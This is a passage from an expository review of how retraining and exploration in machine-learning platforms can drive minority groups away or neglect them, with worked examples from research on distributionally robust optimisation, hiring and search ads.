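and its largest eigenvalue is 4. (The paper prints the curvature as 1/2, which is its inverse, but gets the right answer.) The right side is $2(1-1/e)/(1/e) = 2(e-1)$, or about 3.4. Since 4 is larger, equal treatment is unstable.

High retention doesn't stop an imbalance between the groups from growing. If users are more forgiving and the retention rate is $e^{-0.1 \times \text{loss}}$, the platform keeps 90% of them at the fair point, but an imbalance still grows by about 9% per period. If they are much less forgiving and the rate is $e^{-2 \times \text{loss}}$, the platform keeps only 14%, and an imbalance shrinks by about a third per period. Equal numbers of newcomers pull the groups back towards equality, and this effect is stronger when retention is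 low because newcomers then make up most of the users.

In the original example, $\theta$ eventually reaches one group's preferred value. That group then has no loss, keeps all its members, and grows by 1,000 users every period. The other group has a loss of 4 and a retention rate of 1.8%, so it settles at about 1,019 users, nearly all of whom have just arrived. Both groups gain 1,000 new users every period, so an operator who tracked only sign-ups would see no difference between them.

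Other kinds of model are even more fragile. If the loss is the distance instead of the squared distance, the best $\theta$ is the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as that group has one more user than the other. No retention function can then make equal treatment stable.

The instability arises because groups with different needs share one model. If the platform could choose a separate number for each group, both slopes would be zero at the optimum, so the left side of the condition would be zero and the fixed point would be stable. The risk is therefore greatest where a platform uses one simple model for people with different needs and can't tell from its data who needs what.

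### How long the drift takes to appear

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that separates two kinds of example with a straight line. Two groups each gain 1,000 users per period. One line works well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone is only 50% accurate on the other. Both groups start at the same size and with similarly high accuracy.

Random differences gave one group slightly more data. In most runs, accuracy for the group that fell behind dropped quickly after about 300 rounds of retraining. In the run illustrated, almost none of the data came from that group after 500 rounds. An audit at launch, or even 100 rounds later, would probably have found nothing wrong.

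Assuming a constant flow of newcomers is optimistic, since people often join a platform because others like them already use it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation of about 1,000 users in which a new user replaces each one who leaves, and the newcomer's group is drawn in proportion to the current mix. The two groups started with 496 and 504 members, but in the long run the group that started with 504 made up only 8.9% of users. Chance alone can produce such a result under this rule, because nothing pulls the groups' shares back to where they started.

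Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, ask how large a majority has to be before the other group leaves. In their model, a recommender must infer from a user's features whether the user likes popular or niche items. The user's group visits more often after a correct guess and less often after a wrong one, and the recommender adapts much faster than the users do. Shashidhar and colleagues prove that the two groups can't both disappear, and they derive a threshold for the share of popular-taste users above which the system starts to lose the niche group.

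The threshold can be surprisingly low. It is 35% in the main simulation, so the niche group disappears even when it makes up half of the population. The popular group's features are more pronounced in that simulation, which gives the group more influence over the model than its size alone would. If the two groups' features point in opposite directions, the recommender can tell the groups apart and both stay, whatever their shares.

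The threshold also moves as people's habits change. In one run, visits from both groups rose at first. The threshold then fell from 53% to 49%, just below the popular group's actual share of 50%, and the niche group began to leave. An early rise in both groups' activity therefore doesn't guarantee that the niche group will stay.

Shashidhar and colleagues, two of whom work at Amazon Music, compared the theory with about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Nearly half of the users who mostly played niche items went 30 days without activity, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. The 30-day cut-off counts infrequent listeners as lost, and the logs don't show whether retraining caused the difference. When the researchers fitted their model to the logs and ran it forward, it predicted that the niche group would disappear.

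One proposed remedy, which worked in experiments, is to train the recommender so that its error rates are equal for the two groups. This requires knowing which group each user belongs to. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) also argues that the right fairness rule depends on how users respond to it.

### Protecting groups without knowing who belongs to them

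Many platforms have no group labels. Hashimoto and colleagues propose *distributionally robust optimisation*, or DRO, which needs only a guess at the size of the smallest group worth protecting. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data as they are. DRO imagines an adversary who can give some users more weight and others less, within a limit, and minimises the average loss under the worst weighting:

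$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{dro}}(\theta; r) = \sup_{Q:\, D(Q\|P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)], \qquad D(Q\|P) = \int \left(\frac{dQ}{dP} - 1\right)^2 dP.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the actual data, $Q$ is the reweighted version, $\ell(\theta; Z)$ is the loss on an example $Z$, and the radius $r$ limits how much the weights can differ from 1.

Consider a group that makes up 10% of users. The adversary can turn the full data into that group's data by multiplying its members' weights by 10 and everyone else's by zero. No weight then differs from 1 by more than 9, so the distance $D$ is at most $9^2 = 81$. If the radius is 81, this weighting is one of the adversary's options, and the worst-case loss must be at least as high as the group's own loss. By pushing the worst case down, the platform lowers a ceiling on the loss of *every* group of that size or larger, including groups nobody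 has thought of. For a group with share $\alpha$, the radius is

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)^2.$$

A radius of 81 is larger than necessary. Only a tenth of the weights differ from 1 by 9, while the rest differ by 1, so the distance is $0.1 \times 81 + 0.9 \times 1 = 9$. In general, a radius of $1/\alpha - 1$ is enough. An operator who uses 81 is guarding against groups as small as 1.2%, and may give up more average performance than intended.

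The same worst-case loss can be written without an adversary, which makes it easier to compute:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{dro}}(\theta; r) = \inf_{\eta}\left\{ C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\ell(\theta; Z)-\eta)_+^2\bigr]} + \eta \right\}.$$

The constant $C$ grows with the radius. The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero, so the method ignores users whose loss is below the threshold $\eta$ and squares the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, users with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 contribute 0, 0.01 and 0.25, so the worst-served user counts 25 times as much as the one in the middle. In practice, the operator can try several thresholds and run ordinary training software with this modified loss.

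Suppose 90% of users want $-1$, 10% want 1, and each user's loss is the distance between the value they want and the value the model outputs. Ordinary training gives about $-1$, which leaves the minority with a loss of about 2. DRO gives a value close to 0, about equally far from what each group wants, so the majority's loss rises from almost nothing to about 1.

DRO works best when losses differ more between groups than within them. If a group that is well served on average includes a few people with very high losses, the method may focus on those people rather than on a group with a higher average loss.

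The guarantee extends over time if the protected group stays large enough. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group's share remains above a chosen minimum $\alpha_{\min}$ as long as its retention rate is at least

$$1 - \frac{(1-\nu_{\max})\,b_k}{\alpha_{\min}\sum_j b_j},$$

where $\nu_{\max}$ is an upper limit on any group's retention rate. The group must start above the minimum, and so must its share of arrivals. Suppose the limit is 0.9, the operator wants the group to stay above 10% of users, and the group supplies 20% of arrivals. Its retention must then be at least 0.8. The group can lose members twice as fast as the best-served group because its share of arrivals is twice the target. Checking this condition on a real platform is hard, as they acknowledge, because it requires knowing how retention depends on loss.

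In the straight-line simulation, DRO kept the worse-off group's accuracy at about 80%, while it collapsed under ordinary training. Even when that group made up only 1% of the data, its accuracy with DRO was 75%.

### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues then tested DRO on people. They took 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated demographic group into African American English and Standard American English. They trained five autocomplete systems the ordinary way and five with DRO, using data in which African American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets.

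Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then used a mouse and an on-screen keyboard to copy ten tweets each, with help from one of the systems. For every system, 50 workers typed tweets in African American English and 50 typed tweets in Standard American English, giving 1,000 responses in total. Afterwards they rated the task from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system's suggestions for their own writing. The researchers counted a yes as retention, estimated how retention varied with the mix of training data, and put the result into the retention equation.

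For African American English, retention rose from 0.70 with ordinary training to 0.85 with DRO, and median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0. Both fell slightly for Standard American English. The gain in retention halves attrition for African American English, from 30% to 15%. If those rates held and arrivals stayed constant, the group would end up with twice as many users as with ordinary training.

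However, the experiment didn't track real departures. Each worker used a system once, and the later periods were simulated because a real online experiment would have cost too much. Workers also copied strangers' tweets in a dialect they didn't choose and may not speak, so they couldn't easily judge whether the suggestions would suit someone who does. The satisfaction score came from a question about how happy workers were with the paid task, so it may partly reflect the pay or the clumsy keyboard. With 50 workers per condition, a measured rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

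Under DRO the minority was more satisfied than the majority, which the training objective doesn't explain. Workers' comments suggest they valued help with slang more than help with common words. A platform's measure of loss can therefore differ from what its users care about, so a guarantee on that loss doesn't ensure that users are satisfied.

The experiment supports the claim that DRO can make a shared model more useful for a minority dialect, but it is weak evidence about how many people would stay.

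### Bad data and high-stakes decisions

A method that gives the most weight to the worst-fitting examples also gives weight to errors. A good model will have a high loss on a mislabeled example, just as it might on a member of a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues warn about this and leave open whether any algorithm can protect unknown groups while remaining robust to bad data.

*DORO* (2021) found that on real data DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-off group, and that its accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. Removing likely outliers made DRO accurate and stable, and adding new ones undid the improvement. *Contextures* (2025) describes such a test on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, with four groups defined by race and sex. Wrong labels badly harmed DRO but hardly affected ordinary training.

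*DORO* proposes filtering out suspected outliers during training, which improved accuracy and stability. But an operator can't be sure what such a filter removes. If a minority is tiny and the current model fits it very badly, the filter may remove its members first.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) gave the first efficient method with proven guarantees when some training data are corrupted and the future population also differs from the past one. The error grows with the square root of the corrupted share, so four times as much corruption roughly doubles it. This partly answers the open question, for a limited class of models. The method measures the distance between distributions by how far data points would have to move, so the operator can no longer use the size of a minority to choose the radius.

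Hashimoto and colleagues also say that their method is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice or admissions. DRO protects people with high losses, and they may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. Where the law or history already identifies a group, the operator should measure that group's outcomes directly.

### When reweighting makes the system swing

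DRO corrects a static dataset, but on a platform the correction changes who uses the service next. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this feedback prevents the system from reaching a stable state.

As before, one group wants 1, the other wants $-1$, and the platform picks a single number $\theta$. The first group's share of users is $0.5(1+\theta)$, so whichever group the platform favours grows at once. The first group starts at 40% of users and is worse off, so the platform raises its weight to 60%, which moves $\theta$ to 0.2. The first group now makes up 60% of users and the second group is worse off, so the platform raises the second group's weight to 60%, which moves $\theta$ to $-0.2$. This cycle repeats forever, and each group is underserved in every other round.

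This example proves less than it seems to, because in each round the platform reweights users according to their losses under the previous model, and those losses are out of date once the new model is in place. The full DRO problem is to find the $\theta$ that minimizes the worst-case loss over all allowed weightings. Here that $\theta$ is 0 in the first round, because with any other choice the adversary can shift weight to the group that is further away. Each group then makes up half of the users, and $\theta$ stays at 0.

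The instability here comes from a strong correction based on old information. This is still a practical danger, because raising the weight of whichever group did worst last month is a simple and natural policy.

Jin and colleagues propose a gentler version. Each group's weight is proportional to

$$p_s\,(1 + \rho\, \mathcal{L}_s),$$

where $p_s$ is its share of users, $\mathcal{L}_s$ is its loss in the previous round, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the correction. Applied to the same two groups with $\rho = 0.5$, the rule takes $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.07, then 0.02, then 0.01. They also propose adding squared losses to the training objective as a penalty, and one form of this needs no group labels.

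These methods provably converge if the training problem is well behaved and users don't react too strongly to changes in the model. The limit on how strongly users may react gets tighter as $\rho$ increases, so an operator who wants more fairness can tolerate less volatility from users. In tests on handwritten digits with a small neural network, which the theory doesn't cover, some settings were unstable, although the methods still reduced the gap between groups.

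A common alternative is to penalise the *differences* between groups' losses. This can also fail, because it can make the training objective non-convex, and the convergence proofs rely on convexity.

In *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026) prove that a different form of repeated robust training converges under standard regularity conditions when people adapt their behaviour to the model, so robust training isn't inherently unstable either. The safest course for an operator is probably to change weights gradually and check after each change whether the worst-served group is still the same.

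### When users can go somewhere else

Many users who leave a service go to a rival, which then learns from their data. The discussion so far has left this out. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study several services that each retrain on their current users, while groups of users move towards whichever service suits them better.

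The total loss over all users never rises in this model. In the outcomes that last, each group generally uses a single service, so the services specialise. A small group can do better than it would under a monopoly, because enough of its members may end up on one service for that service to learn what they need.

But this depends on where the services start. Suppose 45% of users want 0, another 45% want 1, and a minority of 10% want 5. Each service picks the average for its own users, and the loss is again the squared distance:

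| | Majority group at 0 | Majority group at 1 | Minority at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service for everyone | 0.90 | 0.00 | 16.4 |
| Two services, minority shares with the group at 1 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 10.7 |
| Two services, minority has its own | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Both two-service outcomes are stable because no group would gain by switching and neither service can serve its current users better. The minority is far better off in the last row, but nothing moves the market there from the row above. Dean and colleagues show that the worst-off group's loss can be arbitrarily high even when the total loss is as low as possible. In their simulations, adding services lowered the total loss but left some groups worse off.

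Services in that model react passively to whoever turns up. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) considers platforms that choose which generative model to offer in order to win users, and finds that a large enough majority can lead them all to offer the same one. Suppose model A has a quality of 0.8 for the 90% majority and 0.4 for the minority, while model B has 0.7 and 0.8. If two platforms both offer A, each has half of the users. A platform that switched to B would win the whole minority but lose its majority users, so its share would fall from 50% to 10%. If twenty platforms all offered A, each would have 5% of users, and one that switched to B would raise its share to 10%.

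However, giving platforms more models to choose from can lower the average quality that users receive. In one example from Wei and colleagues, adding a third model lowered it from 0.85 to 0.84, because both platforms adopted the new model, which was good for everyone, and dropped the two that had each been best for one type of user.

Competition also affects what a platform can learn about the people it has lost. *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (2024) proved that services that update independently, one user at a time, converge to a local optimum of their combined loss. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) shows that a service at such an optimum can be excellent for its own users and arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole. It gets no data from the people it serves badly, so it can't learn to serve them better.

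One proposed remedy is for the service to query competing models, treat their answers as if they were correct, and add them to its own training data. In an experiment with census data, this raised one service's accuracy on the full population from about 60% to 78%, within about a percentage point of a model trained on everyone. Around 50 queries were enough for most of the gain.

A platform that has already driven a minority away might be able to improve this way without experimenting on the few members who remain. It would need a rival that serves the minority well and some knowledge of what the missing users are like. The experiments also used made-up loyalties, assigned by sorting people into clusters, so they don't show whether a real minority would return once the service improved.

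## When too little is tried for a small group

A platform can also serve a group badly for years without anyone leaving. After a few unlucky trials, a greedy policy can drop an option that suits the group and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, calls this kind of situation a *learning trap*.

Suppose a platform knows from long experience that minority users click on item A 30% of the time. They would click on item B 60% of the time, but B is new, so the platform shows it to five of them and then follows a greedy policy. If no more than one of the five clicks, B's average is at most 20%, and the group never sees B again. The probability of this is

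$$0.4^5 + 5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^4 \approx 0.087.$$

So about one time in eleven, the group loses 0.3 expected clicks on every later visit. A group ten times as large would supply 50 trials instead of five, and the chance that B's average fell below 30% would be about one in 200,000.

Good early luck does little lasting harm. If a poor item gets several early clicks, the platform keeps showing it until its average click rate falls towards the true level, then drops it.

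### A hiring market without prejudice

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, show how the trap can arise in a job market where nobody is prejudiced and both groups are equally skilled. Firms hire one after another, one worker each. Every firm sees each candidate's group and characteristics, such as an exam score, and can look up how earlier hires turned out. With a single score $x$, a worker's skill is

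$$y = \theta_g\, x + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is luck and $\theta_g$ is the value of one point of the score in group $g$. The true value is the same in both groups. Firms don't know this, and they estimate it separately because a test or a reference letter may mean different things for different groups. Each firm then hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. The firms are *myopic*: each hires only once, so it gains nothing from what later firms learn.

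Take the settings from the paper's simulations, in which $\theta$ is positive, scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and luck also has a standard deviation of 2. Let the true $\theta$ be 1. Suppose the first two minority hires both scored 2 but were unlucky, and their skill turned out to be 0 and 1. The firms use ridge regression, which pulls estimates from small samples towards zero, so their estimate is

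$$\hat\theta = \frac{2 \times 0 + 2 \times 1}{2^2 + 2^2 + 1} \approx 0.22.$$

A minority candidate who scores 7 now has a predicted skill of 1.6, although the true expected skill is 7. If the firms judge the majority correctly, any majority candidate with a score above 1.6 gets the job instead. A single majority rival scores below 1.6 about 24% of the time, so a minority candidate this good has a reasonable chance of being hired, which would improve the estimate. Ten majority rivals all score below 1.6 only about once in two million rounds.

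Small groups are more likely to fall into this trap. Komiyama and Noda prove that when each round has one candidate from each group, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms, $N$. But when each round has one minority candidate and more than $\log_2 N$ majority candidates, there is a substantial chance that no firm ever hires from the minority again after the initial sample, and expected regret grows almost in proportion to $N$. The imbalance needn't be large, since $\log_2 N$ is about 10 for a thousand firms and 20 for a million.

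The result is inefficient as well as unfair. In the main simulations, each round had ten majority and two minority candidates. Because the groups were equally skilled, the best candidate belonged to the minority in one round out of six, and firms in the trap passed that person over every time.

### Paying firms to explore, or requiring an interview

One remedy is a subsidy based on the upper confidence bound. The government pays the firm the difference between a candidate's predicted skill and the highest skill consistent with the data. If those are 1.6 and 8, the subsidy is 6.4. The subsidy shrinks as firms learn more about the group, and its total cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms.

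Komiyama and Noda also propose a cheaper "hybrid" version of the subsidy that ends once uncertainty falls below a threshold. After that, ordinary variation among candidates gives the minority enough chances for learning to continue. As more firms hire, regret grows at about the same rate as under the permanent subsidy, but the total subsidy hardly grows. In simulations, the hybrid also had lower regret, probably because it avoided exploring the minority more than necessary.

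The other remedy is the *Rooney Rule*, which began in American football and requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate for each job. In the model, a firm interviews two finalists and learns something new about each. A strong interview can outweigh a low prediction, and the resulting hire supplies the missing data. But if interviews reveal little, the firm keeps rejecting the minority finalist. Onuchic also cites work by Fershtman and Pavan in which such rules may backfire if employers evaluate minority candidates less accurately.

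The rule has a drawback even after firms have learned to judge both groups correctly. When ten of the twelve candidates belong to the majority, the best two are often both from that group, and the rule excludes one of them. In a simulation, keeping the rule for all 1,000 rounds produced more regret than having no policy. Dropping it after 100 rounds gave lower regret and fairer hiring.

The case for stopping exploration early depends on old data staying useful. In *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi assume instead that a firm judges a group well only if it has hired from that group recently. If the firm's initial ability to judge the group is below a threshold, hiring falls to zero. Otherwise, it settles at a steady rate. The threshold is higher for smaller groups. A short, drastic intervention can lift a group over it permanently, but the benefits of a mild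 one disappear when it ends, however long it lasted. Data also go stale quickly on a platform whose catalogue changes every week. An operator who ends an exploration programme should therefore keep checking the group's results.

### Evidence from a large employer

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) tested an exploring rule on 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in business and data analysis. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. The researchers asked whom an algorithm would have chosen to interview.

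Li and colleagues first trained a supervised model on the applications from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an interview would lead to a hire. Firms commonly train such a model once and leave it unchanged, but they retrained theirs after every 100 applicants to give it a better chance in the comparison. The exploring rule started from the same predictions but added an upper-confidence-bound bonus for applicants whose characteristics were rare in the training data.

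| | Recruiters | Updating supervised model | Exploring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of interviews leading to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The supervised model selected few of them even when it was updated, because it could learn only from the people it selected.

The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates, since nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done in an interview. Li and colleagues inferred the rates from similar applicants whom the company did interview. That would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data don't record. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, so hidden information probably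 played little role. A harder problem is that "quality" here means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. If the interviewers were biased, both algorithms learned from that bias.

The gap between 32% and 27% would amount to about 114 hires over the 2,275 interviews in the test period. That may overstate how many hires exploring loses in the long run. When the researchers followed the two algorithms over time, they found no statistically significant difference, and by the end the estimates were essentially equal.

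The exploring rule also worked without information on race, ethnicity or gender. Black and Hispanic applicants then made up 14% of those it selected, still a larger share than among the recruiters' selections. A quota that made the supervised model's selections match the mix of applicants did worse, lowering the model's estimated hiring rate to about 10%. The researchers think this is because the quota required about one Black or Hispanic selection in every 100 applicants, however strong that batch was, whereas the exploring rule could choose several from one batch and none from the next.

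Neither algorithm visibly learned anything during the test period, so these results don't show that exploration corrected a mistaken estimate. To study learning, Li and colleagues simulated a change in which Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until all of them would have been hired after an interview, while other applicants stayed the same. They then used each algorithm to score one fixed set of applicants at different dates, to see how quickly its scores reflected the change.

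The exploring rule quickly selected more Black applicants, at first mainly because of the bonus and later because those it had already selected had succeeded. By the end, almost everyone it selected was Black. The supervised model reached the same result, but much more slowly. The difference between the two was largest when the improving group was one that the supervised model rarely selected. No real group changes this much in a year, so the simulation supports the direction of the effect but not its size. It also shows that a greedy model won't necessarily keep passing over a group if it still selects a few of its members.

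### From applicants to users

Job applicants are providers, so they gain from being chosen even as an experiment. A user in an experiment may just get a bad recommendation, so an exploration bonus that helps minority applicants could harm minority users by giving them too many failed trials.

The problem of missing data carries over to platforms. When items compete for one place in a feed, ten suited to the majority and two to the minority, an unlucky start can keep the minority's items out in the same way. But a platform has more reason to explore than a firm that hires once, because it will serve the same users again and can profit from what it learns. It needs no subsidy to explore, though its managers may still act like myopic firms if they judge every change by this week's clicks.

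The kind of feedback also affects how much gets tried. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm chooses between two workers and slightly prefers one. If the firm sees only successes, its opinion of the favourite falls each day without a success, and it soon gives the other worker a chance. If it sees only failures, its opinion of the favourite rises each day without a failure, and the other worker may never get a turn. Similarly, a platform that changes its recommendations only after complaints may never try anything else for users who put up with mediocre ones.

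### Why epsilon-greedy avoids variable rewards

An algorithm can keep exploring and still neglect what a minority wants. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) study epsilon-greedy when the share of random rounds shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that every option keeps getting trials. All the options have the same average reward, and one of them gives exactly that reward every time. If the other options' rewards vary symmetrically around the average, the probability that the algorithm chooses the steady option approaches one, even though nobody programmed it to avoid risk.

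Suppose the steady option always gives a reward of 0 and the variable one gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the algorithm picks the variable option in 95% of rounds while that option's average is above zero, but in only 5% of rounds while it is below. New data therefore soon correct an average that is too high, but the option looks poor for much longer after bad luck because the algorithm tries it only once in twenty rounds on average.

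This bias doesn't show up in regret, because choosing either option loses no reward on average. The bias also lasts for a while when the variable option is better.

The effect requires rewards that differ in more than their average. It wouldn't occur on a platform that counts only clicks, because two items with the same click rate have the same variance, regardless of who clicks. Watch times can have the same average but different variances. An item that everyone watches for six minutes has the same average as one that a tenth of users watch for an hour and the rest skip. The second could be a minority's favourite, yet there is a 35% chance that the first ten viewers all skip it. These rewards are lopsided, but in the simulations epsilon-greedy still avoided risk when rewards weren't symmetric, though not completely.

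Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections. The algorithm can divide each reward by the square root of the probability with which it chose that option, which gives rare trials more weight, or it can add a bonus for uncertainty, as an upper confidence bound rule does. Under suitable conditions, both corrections remove the preference for steady rewards. Haupt and Narayanan also warn that lending algorithms could turn away minority applicants with more variable credit histories, but they don't test this on lending data.

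For recommendations, removing the bias only partly solves the problem. If one in ten users would love an item and the rest would skip it, the platform also needs to identify the users who would love it, because showing the item to everyone is a poor way to serve them.

### When the platform can't tell who wants what

*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models an algorithm designed to show every user the content that suits their group, minority or majority. The algorithm is given which content suits each group, but has only a noisy signal of which group each user belongs to. The minority can lose out even though the algorithm makes the best possible use of its data.

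Suppose the signal averages 0 for minority users and 1 for majority users, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\kappa$. If the minority's share is $\alpha$, the algorithm should show minority content only when the signal is below

$$x^* = \frac{1}{2} + \kappa^2 \ln\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

When the groups are the same size, the boundary is halfway between the two averages. For a minority of 10%, the logarithm is −2.2, so more noise moves the boundary down until even a typical minority user falls on the wrong side of it. (The paper later prints this boundary with the logarithm halved, which doesn't follow from its starting equation.)

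Averaging four independent observations of a user halves the noise. If a single observation has a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives these results for a 10% minority:

| Observations per user | Minority users shown minority content | Majority users shown majority content | Minority content as a share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | over 99% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 46% | 98% | 6.2% |
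| 16 | 93% | over 99% | 9.8% |

The majority gets good recommendations almost from the first visit. Most minority users get the wrong ones until the platform has observed them several times, and some may have left by then. Testing more content wouldn't help here, because the platform is unsure about what new users like, not about the content. Asking them could help.

Haupt proves that when noise affects both types symmetrically, minority content gets at most the minority's share of recommendations. Without symmetry, its share can be anywhere from zero to twice the minority's size. The upper limit requires signals that clearly identify some majority users but make others look just like the minority. The algorithm can then show minority content to the whole minority and to an equal number of majority users. If the minority is 10% of users, 89% of the majority still gets the right content in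 that case, whereas no minority users do in the minority's worst case.

### Exploring before popularity takes over

Early mistakes can also harm creators. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, simulate a new platform whose users all agree on which creators are best. In each round, the platform recommends one creator to each user, who follows that creator only if they are better than everyone the user already follows. A popularity-based recommender favours creators with more followers, so an early lead tends to grow. The outcome counts as fair to a creator who ranks at least as high by followers as by quality, so the second-best creator, for instance, must be among the two most followed.

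The remedy is to structure the first two rounds. The platform divides users equally among all ordered pairs of creators and shows each user the two creators in their assigned order, one per round. Users follow the first creator they see, and follow the second only if it is better. With 100 creators there are 9,900 ordered pairs, so 49,500 users provide five for each. After the first round, every creator has 495 followers. After the second, the best has 990, the worst still has 495, and the others fall between them in order of quality.

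The platform can then return to its usual recommender. Across 20,000 simulated runs, the outcome was fair to each creator at least 80% of the time. Without the balanced start, the worst-treated creator got a fair outcome 57% of the time with popularity-based recommendations and 58% with random ones. More random exploration therefore didn't make outcomes as fair as a balanced start did. The balanced start also didn't reduce users' satisfaction.

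Starting late was much less effective. Jaoua and colleagues used ratings of 100 film noir titles from MovieLens, a public dataset, to give the simulated platform a history. With less than 5% of the historical ratings in place, the structured start still produced fair outcomes more than 70% of the time on average. Its advantage disappeared at about 5%, and with more history, fair outcomes fell to about 40% and the popularity-based recommender did better. The intervention assumes that users have no history, so it can't correct for whom they already follow. As a result, it left some films worse off, especially those of low quality.

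Some unfair outcomes in this model can't be reversed. If every user follows the best and third-best creators, nobody will ever follow the second-best, whatever the platform recommends. This result depends on the model's strict rule for when users follow a creator. Real users also follow creators who aren't their favourites, and new users keep arriving. Jaoua and colleagues suggest running the comparisons on newcomers, whose choices would show whether the existing ranking reflects quality or early luck.

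The method may be hard to use for a minority audience. If minority users have different tastes and the platform mixes them with everyone else, the majority decides which creators get more followers. The platform could run separate comparisons within the minority, but this takes many users if they sometimes misjudge quality. If users make the right choice 90% of the time, then by the paper's formula the platform needs about 22 users per ordered pair to be 95% sure that the better creator ends up with more followers. A minority of 10,000 users would be enough to compare only 21 creators.

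## When a small group bears more of the trial and error

Trying more options on a small group makes the effects of an unlucky start less likely to become permanent, but the group has few visits to spread the trials over. Suppose a platform needs 500 views from each group to learn whether a new item suits it. In ten days, the platform receives 9,000 visits from the majority and 1,000 from the minority. The test takes up 5.6% of the majority's visits and 50% of the minority's. If the item is equally bad for both groups, the minority's average loss per visit is nine times the majority's.

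If the platform picks the test visits at random, a minority user who visits ten times in those ten days will almost certainly see the new item at least once, while a majority user who visits as often has a 44% chance. A single test takes up only 1.4% of the minority's visits over a year. But a platform that starts a new test of this size every ten days uses half of the minority's visits for testing all year.

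The platform could settle for 100 minority views, which would cut the burden to 10% of the minority's visits. But the margin of error would be more than twice as wide, making the platform more likely to drop a good item by mistake. Or it could pool the groups and test on 500 visitors chosen at random. That takes 5% of each group's visits, but only about 50 of the views come from the minority, so the result mostly reflects what the majority likes.

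Adaptive rules narrow the difference but don't remove it. Suppose each group has its own upper confidence bound rule, and the two items have click rates of 0.6 and 0.4. Ignoring luck, the rule shows the weaker item about 300 times to the majority (3% of its visits) and about 130 times to the minority (13%).

A rule that chooses among people as well as items may also pick minority users disproportionately often. *Signed Exposure* (2026), which studies attention that can harm those who receive it, points out that exploration picks recipients because the platform is uncertain about them, and a platform is usually least certain about its smallest groups. Exploring at the same rate for everyone doesn't equalise the burden either. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) found that the same pressure to try new things hurts some users of a recommender more than others.

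### Google ads beside rarer names

In 2013, Sweeney reported that Google searches for names given mostly to Black people brought up ads for criminal background checks more often than searches for names given mostly to white people. Employers often look up job applicants online, so such ads could keep someone from getting an interview. Sweeney couldn't tell whether the advertiser, Google or society was to blame.

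Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, tested one possible cause of apparent discrimination in search ads. Google tries to stop showing ads that people don't want, but it has to show an ad for a while to learn whether people want it. If people rarely search for a name, an unwanted ad may stay beside it for longer.

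The researchers combined 62 first names, each typical of either Black or white Americans, with 14 common surnames, and dropped three combinations that belonged to well-known people. They bought a separate Google ad campaign for each of the remaining 865 names and ran all the campaigns for six weeks in 2019. Every campaign used the same ad, which offered information about government jobs, and the same maximum bid of $10 per click. Google gives each campaign a quality score that depends heavily on how likely people are to click, and it may stop showing an ad whose score is too low.

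| | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly searches per name (Google's past estimates) | 4,618 | 13,011 |
| Average number of times the ad appeared | 13 | 88 |
| Average click rate | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Campaigns with a quality score after six weeks | 74% | 95% |
| Campaigns still eligible to appear after six weeks | 22% | 11% |

Searchers responded to the ad almost the same way whichever kind of name they typed. Whenever Google scored a campaign, the score was low. The ad stayed eligible to appear beside more of the Black names because Google had more often given those campaigns no score. Among names with about 550 searches a month, the gap in eligibility was only 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6.5.

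Price may also explain part of the gap. Rival advertisers bid somewhat less for Black names, and adjusting for price alone reduced the gap from 11 points to 6.5. Lambrecht and Tucker conclude that price plays a small part. That seems to understate its role, although names with few searches may also attract lower bids.

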